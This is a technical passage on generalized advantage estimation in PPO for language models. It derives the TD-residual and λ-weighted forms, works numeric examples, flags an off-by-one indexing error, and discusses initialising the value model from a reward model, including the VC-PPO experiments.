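Each new token brings a reward and leads to a new state, which has its own predicted value. The temporal-difference residual, or TD residual, is the resulting change in the expected return:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The last term is the return predicted before the token. The first two terms, one observed reward and a forecast of the rest, are the prediction after it. Using a forecast in place of rewards not yet counted is called bootstrapping. The residual is positive if the predicted return rose with this token and negative if it fell.

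If $V$ is the true value function, the residual is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Schulman and colleagues prove this for the general case, where the state that follows an action may be random. In text generation the token fully determines the next state, so the residual equals the advantage exactly, as Lambert points out. In the earlier example, the prompt was worth 3 and the first token led to a state worth either 5.5 or 0.5. The first token earns no reward, so its residual is 2.5 or −2.5, which is its true advantage.

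A value model approximates the true value function, and any error in $V(s_{t+1})$ carries into the residual. Including more rewards before bootstrapping makes the estimate depend less on that prediction.

### From one step to many

Adding the next residual, discounted by $\gamma$, gives a two-step estimate:

$$\delta_t + \gamma \delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

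The prediction $V(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every intermediate prediction in a longer sum, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. The $k$-step estimate is

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l r_{t+l} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The $k$-step advantage estimate adds $k$ observed rewards to a forecast of all later rewards, then subtracts the value before the token as a baseline. Most of the return comes from the forecast when $k$ is small, but as $k$ grows, more of it comes from observed rewards, which depend on the random choice of every token over those $k$ steps.

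GAE avoids choosing a single $k$ by averaging all the estimates. The weights shrink by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, with each additional step:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{k-1} \hat{A}_t^{(k)}$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ makes the weights sum to 1. To simplify the average, we can collect the terms that contain a particular residual $\delta_{t+l}$. It appears in every estimate of at least $l+1$ steps, each time multiplied by $\gamma^l$, so its total weight is

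$$(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^l\left(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \lambda^{l+2} + \dots\right) = (1-\lambda)\,\gamma^l \, \frac{\lambda^l}{1-\lambda} = (\gamma\lambda)^l$$

The whole average therefore reduces to one sum of residuals:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

### Responses of finite length

Schulman and colleagues write the sum without an end, but a response stops at its last token $T$. No reward can arrive after that, so the value of the state after the last token is exactly zero. Anything the value model outputs there is irrelevant. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on value estimation for language models, states the finite version in this way:

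$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad V(s_{T+1}) = 0$$

It names TRL, VeRL and OpenRLHF as popular open-source frameworks whose PPO code trains a value model to supply these token-level predictions.

The finite sum is still an average of $k$-step estimates. If $N = T - t + 1$ tokens remain, counting the present one, every estimate of $N$ or more steps is the same, because it already includes all the rewards. The weights of these identical estimates add up to $\lambda^{N-1}$:

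$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat{A}_t^{(k)} + \lambda^{N-1} \hat{A}_t^{(N)}$$

This form is also defined at $\lambda = 1$, where the infinite average would multiply zero by a divergent sum. It then puts all the weight on the last estimate, which uses the full observed return.

The value used after the last recorded token depends on whether the response ended there or the system stopped recording partway through. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) deals with both cases. The value is zero if the response ended, but if the recording stopped early, the calculation must use the predicted value of the state at the cut. Suppose a system stores only the first three tokens of a longer response, the third has a reward of 0.01, and the predicted value is 0.4 before it and 0.7 after it. With no discounting, the third token's residual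 is 0.01 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.31. Using zero for the later value would give −0.39 and penalise the token because later rewards had not yet been collected. Huang and colleagues give an unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, which treats the length limit as a true ending, so zero is the right value after it.

### The calculation in code

Computing each sum separately would repeat most of the work, since the sum for token $t$ contains the sum for token $t+1$ multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$. Implementations therefore start at the last token and work backwards:

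$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \, \hat{A}_{t+1}, \qquad \hat{A}_{T+1} = 0$$

In the pseudocode below, `V[t]` is the prediction before token `t`.

```
next_value = 0
next_advantage = 0
for t = T down to 1:
    delta = r[t] + gamma * next_value - V[t]
    A[t] = delta + gamma * lambda * next_advantage
    next_value = V[t]
    next_advantage = A[t]
```

Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the loop has to begin at each response's last token rather than at the end of the padded array. Otherwise the predictions at padding positions would affect the advantages. Padding positions can also have KL penalties, so Lambert's example code masks the rewards there.

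Some methods start the recursion from a number other than zero. *VAGEN* (2025), which trains multi-turn vision-language agents, first estimates an advantage for each turn. It adds that advantage to the residual of the turn's last token, then works backwards through the turn's earlier tokens.

### Which prediction counts as the value before a token

The value before token $t$ must come from a state that does not contain token $t$. *VAGEN* writes the value as a function of all the tokens before the current one, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses the same convention. A language model's output at a given position depends on the tokens up to and including that position, so the value before token $t$ is the output at token $t-1$. For the first response token, this is the output at the last token of the prompt.

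If the prompt has $P$ tokens, the response has $T$ tokens and the code numbers positions from 0, the required values are at positions $P-1$ to $P+T-2$. The policy's probabilities for the response tokens are at the same positions, because the output at each position predicts the next token. The reward model's score is at position $P+T-1$, on the end-of-text token, so code that takes values and scores from the same slice is off by one.

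Papers also number the states differently, which makes the mistake easier to make. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the state $s_t$ already contains token $y_t$ and the action is $y_{t+1}$. Both conventions are correct, but a formula written for one does not work with arrays indexed for the other.

The error is hard to notice because the code still runs and the numbers look plausible, but it can severely harm learning. If the code uses the output at token $t$ as the value before it, the baseline depends on the token being evaluated, which breaks the condition for an unbiased gradient. A value model trained with the same shift learns the action value $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$, the expected return after the token, instead of $V^\pi(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is then the return minus its expected value given the token. This difference averages to zero for every token, good or bad, so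 the policy has nothing to learn from.

### The four-token example

The four-token response from the first section had rewards of −0.02, −0.05, 0.01 and 0.96. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 at the end of the prompt, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 after the first three tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, the results are:

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | TD residual (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
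|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.345 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.279 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.557 | 0.57 |
| 4 (end of text) | 0.96 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The loop starts with the end-of-text token, whose advantage is its residual, $0.96 + 0 - 0.7 = 0.26$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the third token's advantage is $0.31 + 0.95 \times 0.26 = 0.557$. The second token's is $-0.25 + 0.95 \times 0.557 = 0.279$, and the first token's is $0.08 + 0.95 \times 0.279 = 0.345$.

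At $\lambda = 0$ the second token looks bad. The predicted value fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and the token had a penalty of 0.05, so training would make it less likely. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it looks good, and training would make it more likely. The individual $k$-step estimates explain the change of sign:

| Steps | What the estimate uses | Estimate for token 2 | Weight at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reward 2 and the value before token 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
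| 2 | rewards 2 and 3 and the value before token 4 | 0.06 | 0.0475 |
| 3 | all remaining rewards | 0.32 | 0.9025 |

The one-step estimate relies on the prediction of 0.4 after the second token, but the actual return from that point was 0.97. At $\lambda = 0.95$, over 90% of the weight is on the estimate that includes this return. The second token's advantage changes sign at a $\lambda$ of about 0.55.

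We cannot tell from one response which sign is right. The prediction of 0.4 may have been accurate, and the policy may have happened to follow a poor token with good ones. If the later predictions are accurate too, then over many responses with the same first two tokens, the later residuals would average to zero and the second token's estimated advantage would average −0.25 at every $\lambda$. But 0.4 may also have been too low. If the state after the second token is really worth 0.8 and the other predictions are correct, the token's true advantage is $-0.05 + 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.15$, and the one-step estimate would have the wrong sign in every sample.

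The off-by-one error changes the residuals in the same example. Suppose the value model outputs 0.9 at the end-of-text token, and the code uses 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 as the values before the four tokens. The residuals become −0.22, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.06. The first token's residual now includes the fall in value that the second token caused, and the second token's residual includes the rise that the third token caused.

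*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a smoother case. A five-token response has a final reward of 0.8 and no other rewards, and the predictions rise in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7. The first four residuals are 0.05 each and the last is 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages for the third, fourth and fifth tokens are 0.188, 0.145 and 0.1. Continuing the recursion backwards gives 0.228 for the second token and 0.267 for the first.

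The guide attributes the third token's 0.188 to its contribution to a response that did better than expected, but only 0.05 of that is the token's own residual. The other 0.138 comes from the tokens after it. The first token has the largest advantage because more positive residuals follow it than follow any other token, although it improved the prediction no more than any of the next three did. A token's GAE advantage in a single response therefore doesn't measure that token's contribution alone. Only averaging over many responses can separate its contribution from that of later tokens.

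### Bias at λ = 0

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the TD residual. Later random choices do not affect it, but it is biased if the value model is wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise but not bias, and a biased gradient can lead training to a poor solution. In their robot experiments, one-step estimates were too biased and performed poorly.

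The two-state example shows how the bias arises. Suppose the value model still predicts 3 at the prompt but predicts 2 for the better state and 4 for the worse one. At $\lambda = 0$, the good first token has an advantage of $2 - 3 = -1$ and the bad one has $4 - 3 = 1$, so every sample pushes the policy in the wrong direction. For a single logit that chooses between the tokens, the average gradient is −0.5 instead of the correct 1.25.

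At $\lambda = 1$ the first token's advantage is the final reward minus 3. It is 3 or 2 after the good token and −2 or −3 after the bad one, so the average gradient is 1.25 despite the wrong predictions. Intermediate settings give a weighted average of the results at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the average gradient is $0.05 \times (-0.5) + 0.95 \times 1.25 = 1.16$, and the bias is 5% of what it was at $\lambda = 0$.

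We can write the error in general form. Let $e(s) = V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the value model's error in state $s$, with $e = 0$ after the end of the response. At $\gamma = 1$, the average error of the advantage, given the state and the token, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_t \mid s_t, y_t\big] - A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{k-1} \, \mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t, y_t\big] - e(s_t)$$

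The last term depends only on the state before the token, so it acts as a baseline and does not bias the gradient. The sum contains the errors in later states, which may depend on the token. These errors bias the gradient unless their weighted average is the same for every possible token.

Even an error that is the same in every state can cause bias, because the value after the end is always zero. Suppose every prediction is 2 points too high. At $\lambda = 0$, an ordinary token's advantage uses the difference between two predictions, so the error cancels. The end-of-text token's advantage subtracts only one prediction, so it is 2 points too low, and the policy would learn to stop less often. Predictions that are uniformly too low would encourage it to stop early. At $\lambda = 1$, every token's advantage is 2 points too low, so the average gradient does not change.

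### Noise at λ = 1

At $\lambda = 1$, the residuals add up to the observed return minus the value before the token. In the four-token example, the first token's advantage is $0.90 - 0.5 = 0.40$. The value model supplies only a baseline in this case, so its errors can add noise but not bias. *Le Critique* (2026), a paper on value functions for language models, also notes this.

Even with the true value function, the advantage estimate has considerable noise at $\lambda = 1$. The first residual then equals the advantage and the later ones average zero, so adding them cannot improve the estimate, and $\lambda = 0$ would be the best setting. In the two-state example with correct values, the good first token's estimated advantage is exactly 2.5 at $\lambda = 0$, but 3 or 2 at $\lambda = 1$, depending on the second token.

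The noise accumulates over a long response. With the true value function, the later residuals are also uncorrelated, so their variances add. If $\gamma = 1$ and 400 tokens follow the one being judged, each with a residual of standard deviation $\sigma$, then at $\lambda = 1$ they add noise of standard deviation $20\sigma$ to the advantage. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights shrink quickly enough to keep it near $3\sigma$, even for longer responses. Real residuals vary in size, so these figures only illustrate how the noise grows.

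Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical default for $\lambda$ in language models and warns that a poorly trained value model can make even low-$\lambda$ estimates unreliable. A discount below 1 also reduces noise, but it gives later rewards less weight. Schulman and colleagues point out that this introduces bias even if the value model is perfect, whereas $\lambda < 1$ introduces bias only if the value model is inaccurate.

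### When the only reward comes at the end

With a program that checks answers and no KL penalty, the return from every token is the final reward $R$ (at $\gamma = 1$), so the $\lambda = 1$ advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \delta_{t+l} = R - V(s_t)$$

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) uses this expression as its Monte Carlo estimate, which is based on complete sampled outcomes instead of forecasts. With the same four predictions as before, a correct answer worth 1 gives advantages of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. A wrong answer worth 0 gives −0.5, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.7.

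If the predictions lie between 0 and 1, no token in a correct response can have a negative advantage at $\lambda = 1$, even if it belongs to a wrong step that the policy later corrected. Training makes that step less likely only through other responses, in which it leads to a wrong answer. At $\lambda = 0$, each token before the last has an advantage of $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, so a wrong step can have a negative advantage within a correct response. In this example, the second token has an advantage of −0.2. The $\lambda = 0$ estimate attributes the result to individual tokens more precisely, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

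Ordinary RLHF is close to this case, since the KL penalties are usually small compared with the final score. In one summary that Huang and colleagues logged, the final score was 4.50.

### GAE as reward shaping

Schulman and colleagues offer a second way to understand the formula. Reward shaping is a technique that adds intermediate rewards to a task without changing which actions are better than others. It uses a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replaces each reward with

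$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms telescope, so the discounted return from a state changes only by $-\Phi(s_t)$ if $\Phi$ is zero after the episode ends. This change is the same for every action in that state, so the action value and the state value both fall by $\Phi(s_t)$ and the advantage stays the same.

If $\Phi$ is the value model's prediction, the shaped reward is the TD residual. GAE is then the return computed from shaped rewards, with $\gamma\lambda$ as the discount factor. In the four-token example, shaping replaces rewards of −0.02, −0.05, 0.01 and 0.96 with 0.08, −0.25, 0.31 and 0.26. The total falls from 0.90 to 0.40, and the difference is the value model's first prediction. Almost all the reward was originally at the last token, and shaping spreads it over the response.

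Schulman and colleagues use a response function to describe how an action's effect on reward is spread over time. For each later step, it gives how much the expected reward changes when the current action is known as well as the state. In RLHF, most of a token's effect on the reward appears at the end of the response, perhaps hundreds of steps later. If the rewards are shaped with the true value function, the whole effect appears immediately, in the token's own shaped reward. Shaping with an approximate value function should make at least part of the effect appear earlier.

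This explains why $\lambda = 0.95$ can be reasonable when $\gamma = 0.95$ would be harmful. Applying a discount of 0.95 to the raw rewards would shrink the final score of a 53-token summary to 7% of its size at the first token. Applying the same factor to the shaped rewards mostly removes noise, as long as the value model's estimates already reflect the token's effect. Schulman and colleagues estimate that the steeper discount makes residuals negligible when they are much more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps away, which is 20 tokens at $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$. If the value model's estimates don't reflect an effect until 100 tokens later, the token that caused it gets 0.6% of the credit.

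### TD(λ) and the origin of the formula

The weighted average comes from TD(λ), an older method for learning value functions. TD(λ) averages $k$-step estimates of the return, using the same weights as GAE:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{k-1}\Big(\gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l r_{t+l}\Big)$$

Subtracting $V(s_t)$ from this average gives the GAE advantage. TD(λ) estimates the value of a state, while GAE estimates the advantage of an action. In the four-token example at $\lambda = 0.95$, the averaged return from the first token is $0.5 + 0.345 = 0.845$, which lies between the predicted value of 0.5 and the observed return of 0.90. Many implementations use the averaged return as the value model's training target.

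The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues gave GAE its name, but it credits the formula to earlier work on actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), in *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*, studied algorithms that update the policy after every step instead of waiting for the episode to end. An eligibility trace makes this possible. It is a running sum of the gradients of past actions' log-probabilities, in which older actions gradually fade:

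$$z_t = \gamma\lambda \, z_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

At each step, the algorithm multiplies the trace by the new residual and adds the result to the policy's parameters. If the policy and the value function stay fixed during an episode, the total is the same as with GAE:

$$\sum_{t} \delta_t \, z_t = \sum_{t} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

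Both sides add up the same products of residuals and gradients. The trace applies each residual to all earlier actions, whereas GAE collects all later residuals for each action. RLHF systems have the whole response before they update the model, so the GAE form suits them better.

In a journal version of their analysis, Kimura and Kobayashi (2000) emphasise that the trace lets the policy follow the gradient of the actual return instead of the critic's estimate of it. The critic then serves as a baseline. In simulations of a linear control problem and pole balancing, the policy became fairly good even when the value function was too inaccurate for conventional actor-critic methods, though an accurate value function made learning much faster.

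Schulman and colleagues also credit Wawrzyński's *Real-time reinforcement learning by sequential Actor–Critics and experience replay* (2009), which reused past experience to reduce the number of interactions needed for learning. It used importance weights to correct for the age of the data and capped them to limit their variance. A simulated two-legged runner, Half-Cheetah, learned a successful policy in four hours of simulated time.

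The 2015 paper added a more general analysis, which covers both step-by-step and batch updates, and the reward-shaping interpretation. Because the analysis covered batch updates, Schulman and colleagues could combine the formula with trust-region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used a similar limit when fitting the value function. With these methods they trained neural networks of more than 10,000 parameters to make simulated robots walk and stand up.

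The algorithm also computes the advantages with the old value function before fitting the new one. If the value function were fitted first, and so closely that its predictions matched the batch exactly, every residual would be zero, and so would the policy gradient.

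## Starting the value model as a copy of the reward model

GAE needs a value prediction at every token of the first batch, before the value model has learned from any returns. RLHF systems usually get these early predictions by starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. The copy can already distinguish good finished responses from bad ones, but its outputs on unfinished responses can be badly wrong. In long reasoning tasks, these errors have caused PPO to fail from the start of training.

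### What the copy contains

The value model starts with the reward model's whole transformer and its head, the linear layer that outputs the score. In the TL;DR work, the head also includes the shift that gives the reference summaries an average score of 0. The value model's initial outputs are therefore on the same scale as the scores it has to predict.

The two networks have the same parameters at first, but they do different jobs:

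| | Reward model | Value model |
|---|---|---|
| Text to assess | the finished response | the response so far |
| Positions that supply the outputs | the end-of-text token | the last prompt token up to the token before end-of-text |
| Correct output | the score of this response | the average return if the current policy finishes the response |
| Source of training data | human comparisons | returns of sampled responses |

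The pairwise loss directly trains only the reward model's output at the end-of-text token. GAE never uses the value model's output at that position, because the value before a token is the output one position earlier and no token follows the end-of-text token. When the value model is a fresh copy of the reward model, all the predictions GAE uses therefore come from positions that had no target in reward-model training.

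The copied network must also learn to predict the expected return from a partial answer, instead of scoring the text as a complete one. Suppose the policy has written half an answer, and from there it has a 60% chance of finishing with a score of 3 and a 40% chance of finishing with −1. The expected score is 1.4, but a network that treats the half-written answer as complete might output −4 because the text breaks off mid-sentence. The return also includes the KL penalties, which are not part of reward-model training. They are zero at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and grow as the policy moves away from the reference model.

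### From a shared network to a separate one

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. According to the later paper by Stiennon and colleagues, the policy and the value function in this system shared one transformer. Sharing saves memory because only their output layers are separate.

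Even then, the reward model was a separate network. Ziegler and colleagues had tried several times to merge it with the policy, hoping to save computation and make the reward model harder to exploit. The policy trained on two million sampled responses, but the reward model had at most 60,000 human-labelled samples. Keeping a merged network accurate at both tasks meant training on the same labels many times, which led to overfitting. A value function doesn't have this problem, because every sampled response gives it new targets.

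When the policy and the value function share a network, the value loss changes the layers that produce the next-token probabilities. A new value head makes large errors at first, which produce large gradients. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own transformer so that these updates would not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison, separate networks clearly reached higher rewards, though they use more memory.

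A separate network also let them start the value function from the reward model, which was their standard practice. Their comparison may therefore combine the effects of separation and a better start. It doesn't test the reward-model start against any other start for a separate network.

A value model copied from the reward model also has the same size. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. This saved computation, and OpenAI had found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the value model. The reward model also has to split text into the same tokens as the policy so that its copy can give one prediction per policy token.

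*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, still has the value model share the policy's transformer. It avoids the early damage with a warm-up in which only the value model's loss drives the updates. Without the warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct answers was about 9 percentage points lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. This result supports the 2020 explanation, although the warm-up also changes the policy because it updates the shared layers.

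### Reward model or supervised model

The value model can instead start as a copy of the supervised model, which is also the policy's starting point, with a new scalar head. There is conflicting evidence about which initialisation works better.

Researchers who trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy in 2023 reported that starting the value model from the reward model worked much better for raising the reward model's score than starting it from the supervised model. They based this on preliminary experiments and gave no figures. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) instead reported that both starting points led to similar results, and that pretraining the value model before updating the policy made training more stable.

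In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues started the value model as a copy of the reward model. They say this can greatly improve the first policy gradients and reduce the policy's drift from its starting point, but they cite earlier work for this claim and did not run their own comparison.

Training length may explain the conflict. The value model keeps learning, so its initial weights should matter less over time, and a short run would show a larger difference than a long one. The LLaMA runs had only 390 rounds of sampling and updating, and their performance usually peaked very early. A high learning rate for the value model would also make its initial weights matter less.

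The reward models may also have differed. Two reward models that rank finished responses equally well can still give very different initial predictions as value models, because one may happen to score partial responses sensibly while the other doesn't. An experiment with a single reward model can't show how much of its result is due to the method and how much to that particular model.

The benefit of a better start also depends on $\lambda$. The LLaMA runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the only possible benefit was less noise in the gradient. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a bad start also biases the gradient.

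Starting from the supervised model with a near-zero head also has a weakness, because early tokens get very small advantages when $\lambda$ is well below 1. If every prediction is 0 and the only reward is a final score $R$, the advantage of a token with $n$ tokens after it is $\lambda^n R$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage 100 tokens before the end is 0.6% of the score. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the full score, as in the simplest policy gradient without a baseline. The zero predictions contain no information about the response, but they also don't rise or fall along it as a copied reward model's outputs do.

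### What a copied reward model predicts for partial responses

Huang and colleagues printed a 1-billion-parameter reward model's outputs along one summary, and these outputs show what can go wrong. The table treats each output as the value before the next token and leaves out the KL penalty. It also omits the first token, whose value comes from the end of the prompt, and the middle of the summary, for which the paper gives no outputs.

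| Token | Value before | TD residual (λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | −4.87 | 0.40 | 5.52 |
| 3rd | −4.47 | −1.38 | 5.12 |
| 4th | −5.85 | 0.86 | 6.50 |
| 5th | −4.99 | −2.05 | 5.64 |
| 6th | −7.04 | 0.47 | 7.69 |
| 4th from last | −4.63 | 0.70 | 5.28 |
| 3rd from last | −3.93 | 2.10 | 4.58 |
| 2nd from last | −1.83 | 2.07 | 2.48 |
| Last (end of text) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

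At $\lambda = 1$, every token in the table seems to have done better than expected, the early ones by more than 5 points. These advantages are a poor measure of how good the tokens are, because the reward model gives the unfinished summary a very low output and the finished summary then gets an ordinary score of 0.65. The standard deviation of scores across validation responses was only 1.66 for reward models of this size, so most of an early token's advantage is error in the starting prediction.

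At $\lambda = 1$, these errors add noise but no bias. Because the predictions are too low, the errors also lead to the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines.

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantages follow the changes in output from one token to the next. Training would make the third and fifth tokens less likely and the tokens just before the end much more likely. These changes probably reflect how complete the text looks more than which words improve the summary. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the last four advantages are 4.91, 4.44, 2.46 and 0.41, so the apparent improvement near the end also raises the advantages of earlier tokens.

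The outputs do not rise steadily, and the lowest one printed is at the fifth token. The summary also came from a policy that PPO had already trained, whereas a fresh value model would be given summaries from the supervised model. But Huang and colleagues saw mostly negative outputs before the end-of-text token with every policy and reward model they examined, so the problem is not specific to this summary. Training should remove the pattern, because the value model's targets are returns rather than scores for unfinished text.

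### How low predictions can shorten responses

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) identifies this initial bias as a main cause of PPO's failure on problems that need a long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Its plots of value predictions and advantages by position in the response show that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage was biased upwards.

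The shape of this bias follows from the GAE formula. Suppose the predictions rise by a small amount $c$ with each token, although the true expected return stays the same. With no rewards along the way and $\gamma = 1$, each residual is $c$ when it should be zero. Over the next $N$ tokens, these residuals contribute

$$c\left(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{N-1}\right) = c \, \frac{1 - \lambda^N}{1 - \lambda}$$

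to the advantage. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this is $4.5c$ if the rise continues for 5 tokens and $12.8c$ if it continues for 20, and it levels off at $20c$. Tokens near the end have fewer such residuals after them and so receive a smaller false bonus.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy therefore favours early tokens and writes shorter responses. But making early tokens more likely does not in itself shorten a response. Predictions that are too low explain the shortening more directly, because they make ending the response look better than continuing it.

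Suppose the policy can either give its answer now or check its work for another 1,000 tokens. It has a 50% chance of being right either way, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The true value is 0 in both cases, so both choices have an advantage of 0. But the value model predicts −1 now, and its predictions would rise evenly to 0 over the next 1,000 tokens.

| Choice | True advantage | Average estimate at λ = 0.95 | Average estimate at λ = 1 |
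|---|---|---|---|
| End the response now | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Continue for 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

If the policy ends the response, it receives the real reward immediately, and the average reward of 0 is 1 point above the prediction. If it continues, the next token's advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ consists almost entirely of the tiny rises in the following predictions, because the real reward is too many tokens away to contribute much. Training would therefore make the policy stop earlier even though checking does no harm. At $\lambda = 1$, both choices get the same false bonus, so the preference for stopping disappears.

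### The VC-PPO experiments

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance tested a remedy called value pretraining as part of a method named Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, first fine-tuned on a few dozen examples to write its reasoning before its answer. They trained it on problems from past years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and on other difficult problems they constructed. They tested it on problems from the competition's two most recent years.

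A program checked each final answer and ignored the reasoning. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with no KL penalty. The baseline method was ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a value model copied from a reward model. As soon as training began, the policy's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on the test problems fell. The reward did not obviously favour short responses, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages.

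The paper does not identify the copied reward model, although the checker supplied all the rewards in these runs. With rewards of 1 and −1, the true value lies between −1 and 1, but a reward model's outputs are not limited to that range. The initial error may therefore have included a mismatch of scale as well as low outputs for unfinished text.

Value pretraining fits the value model to the starting policy before that policy changes. Developers sample responses from a fixed policy, such as the supervised model, and train the value model on the responses' full returns, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. They continue until the value loss is low and the explained variance is high. (In the paper, the criterion is low values of both, which must be a slip, because a good fit has high explained variance.) The developers then save the value model and can use it to start any number of later runs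 with the same policy.

During pretraining, the value loss first fell quickly and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think that in the fast phase the predictions move into the right range, and that in the slow phase the value model learns which tokens lead to better results. An ordinary short warm-up might cover only the fast phase.

The main comparison limited the context to about 8,000 tokens. The AIME columns give the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 32 attempts. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and Codeforces is a programming competition site.

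| Method | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ settings | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Full VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |

The full method also trains the value model on full returns throughout the run while keeping a lower λ for the policy. The rise from 5.6 to 41.9 therefore combines two changes. (The larger gain in the paper's introduction, from 5.6 to 49.0, also mixes context lengths, because the higher figure comes from runs with about 16,000 tokens.)

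No row in the table removes value pretraining alone, although the text says that removing either part causes a notable drop. The closest comparison is between plain PPO at 5.6 and the version without separate λ settings at 29.4. If both used $\lambda = 0.95$ throughout, the difference would be the effect of pretraining. But three of the four results in the 29.4 row are identical to those of another run in the paper, which used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the value model. If they are the same run, both λ and pretraining changed. A higher λ can reduce the harm from a bad start, as the stopping example shows, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

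The paper's test of different amounts of pretraining is more informative on this point. All the results below are from 100 steps into policy training.

| Test | 50 pretraining steps | 100 pretraining steps | 150 pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

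Going from 50 to 100 steps improved all four results, which suggests that pretraining does more than bring the predictions into range. Yuan and colleagues recommend 100 steps and suspect overfitting beyond that. The evidence for overfitting is weak, because only the single-attempt AIME result fell clearly at 150 steps, the other three barely changed, and the table has one result per setting with no measure of variation between runs.

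They also report that response length no longer collapsed after value pretraining. This is consistent with their explanation of the failure, although the main table doesn't isolate the cause. They think initialising the value model well matters more when the policy starts strong, because bad early updates can destroy reasoning behaviour that took effort to train.

### Warm-up in more recent work

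Training runs that compute rewards by checking answers often have no reward model to copy. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to do long tasks in a computer terminal, builds its value model from a second full-size network with the policy's architecture, replacing the output layer with a scalar head. The new head has not yet been trained to predict returns, so it needs a warm-up for a different reason than a copied reward model does.

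*T1* measured the quality of the start by explained variance, which compares the value model's errors with the variation in its targets $\hat{V}_t$:

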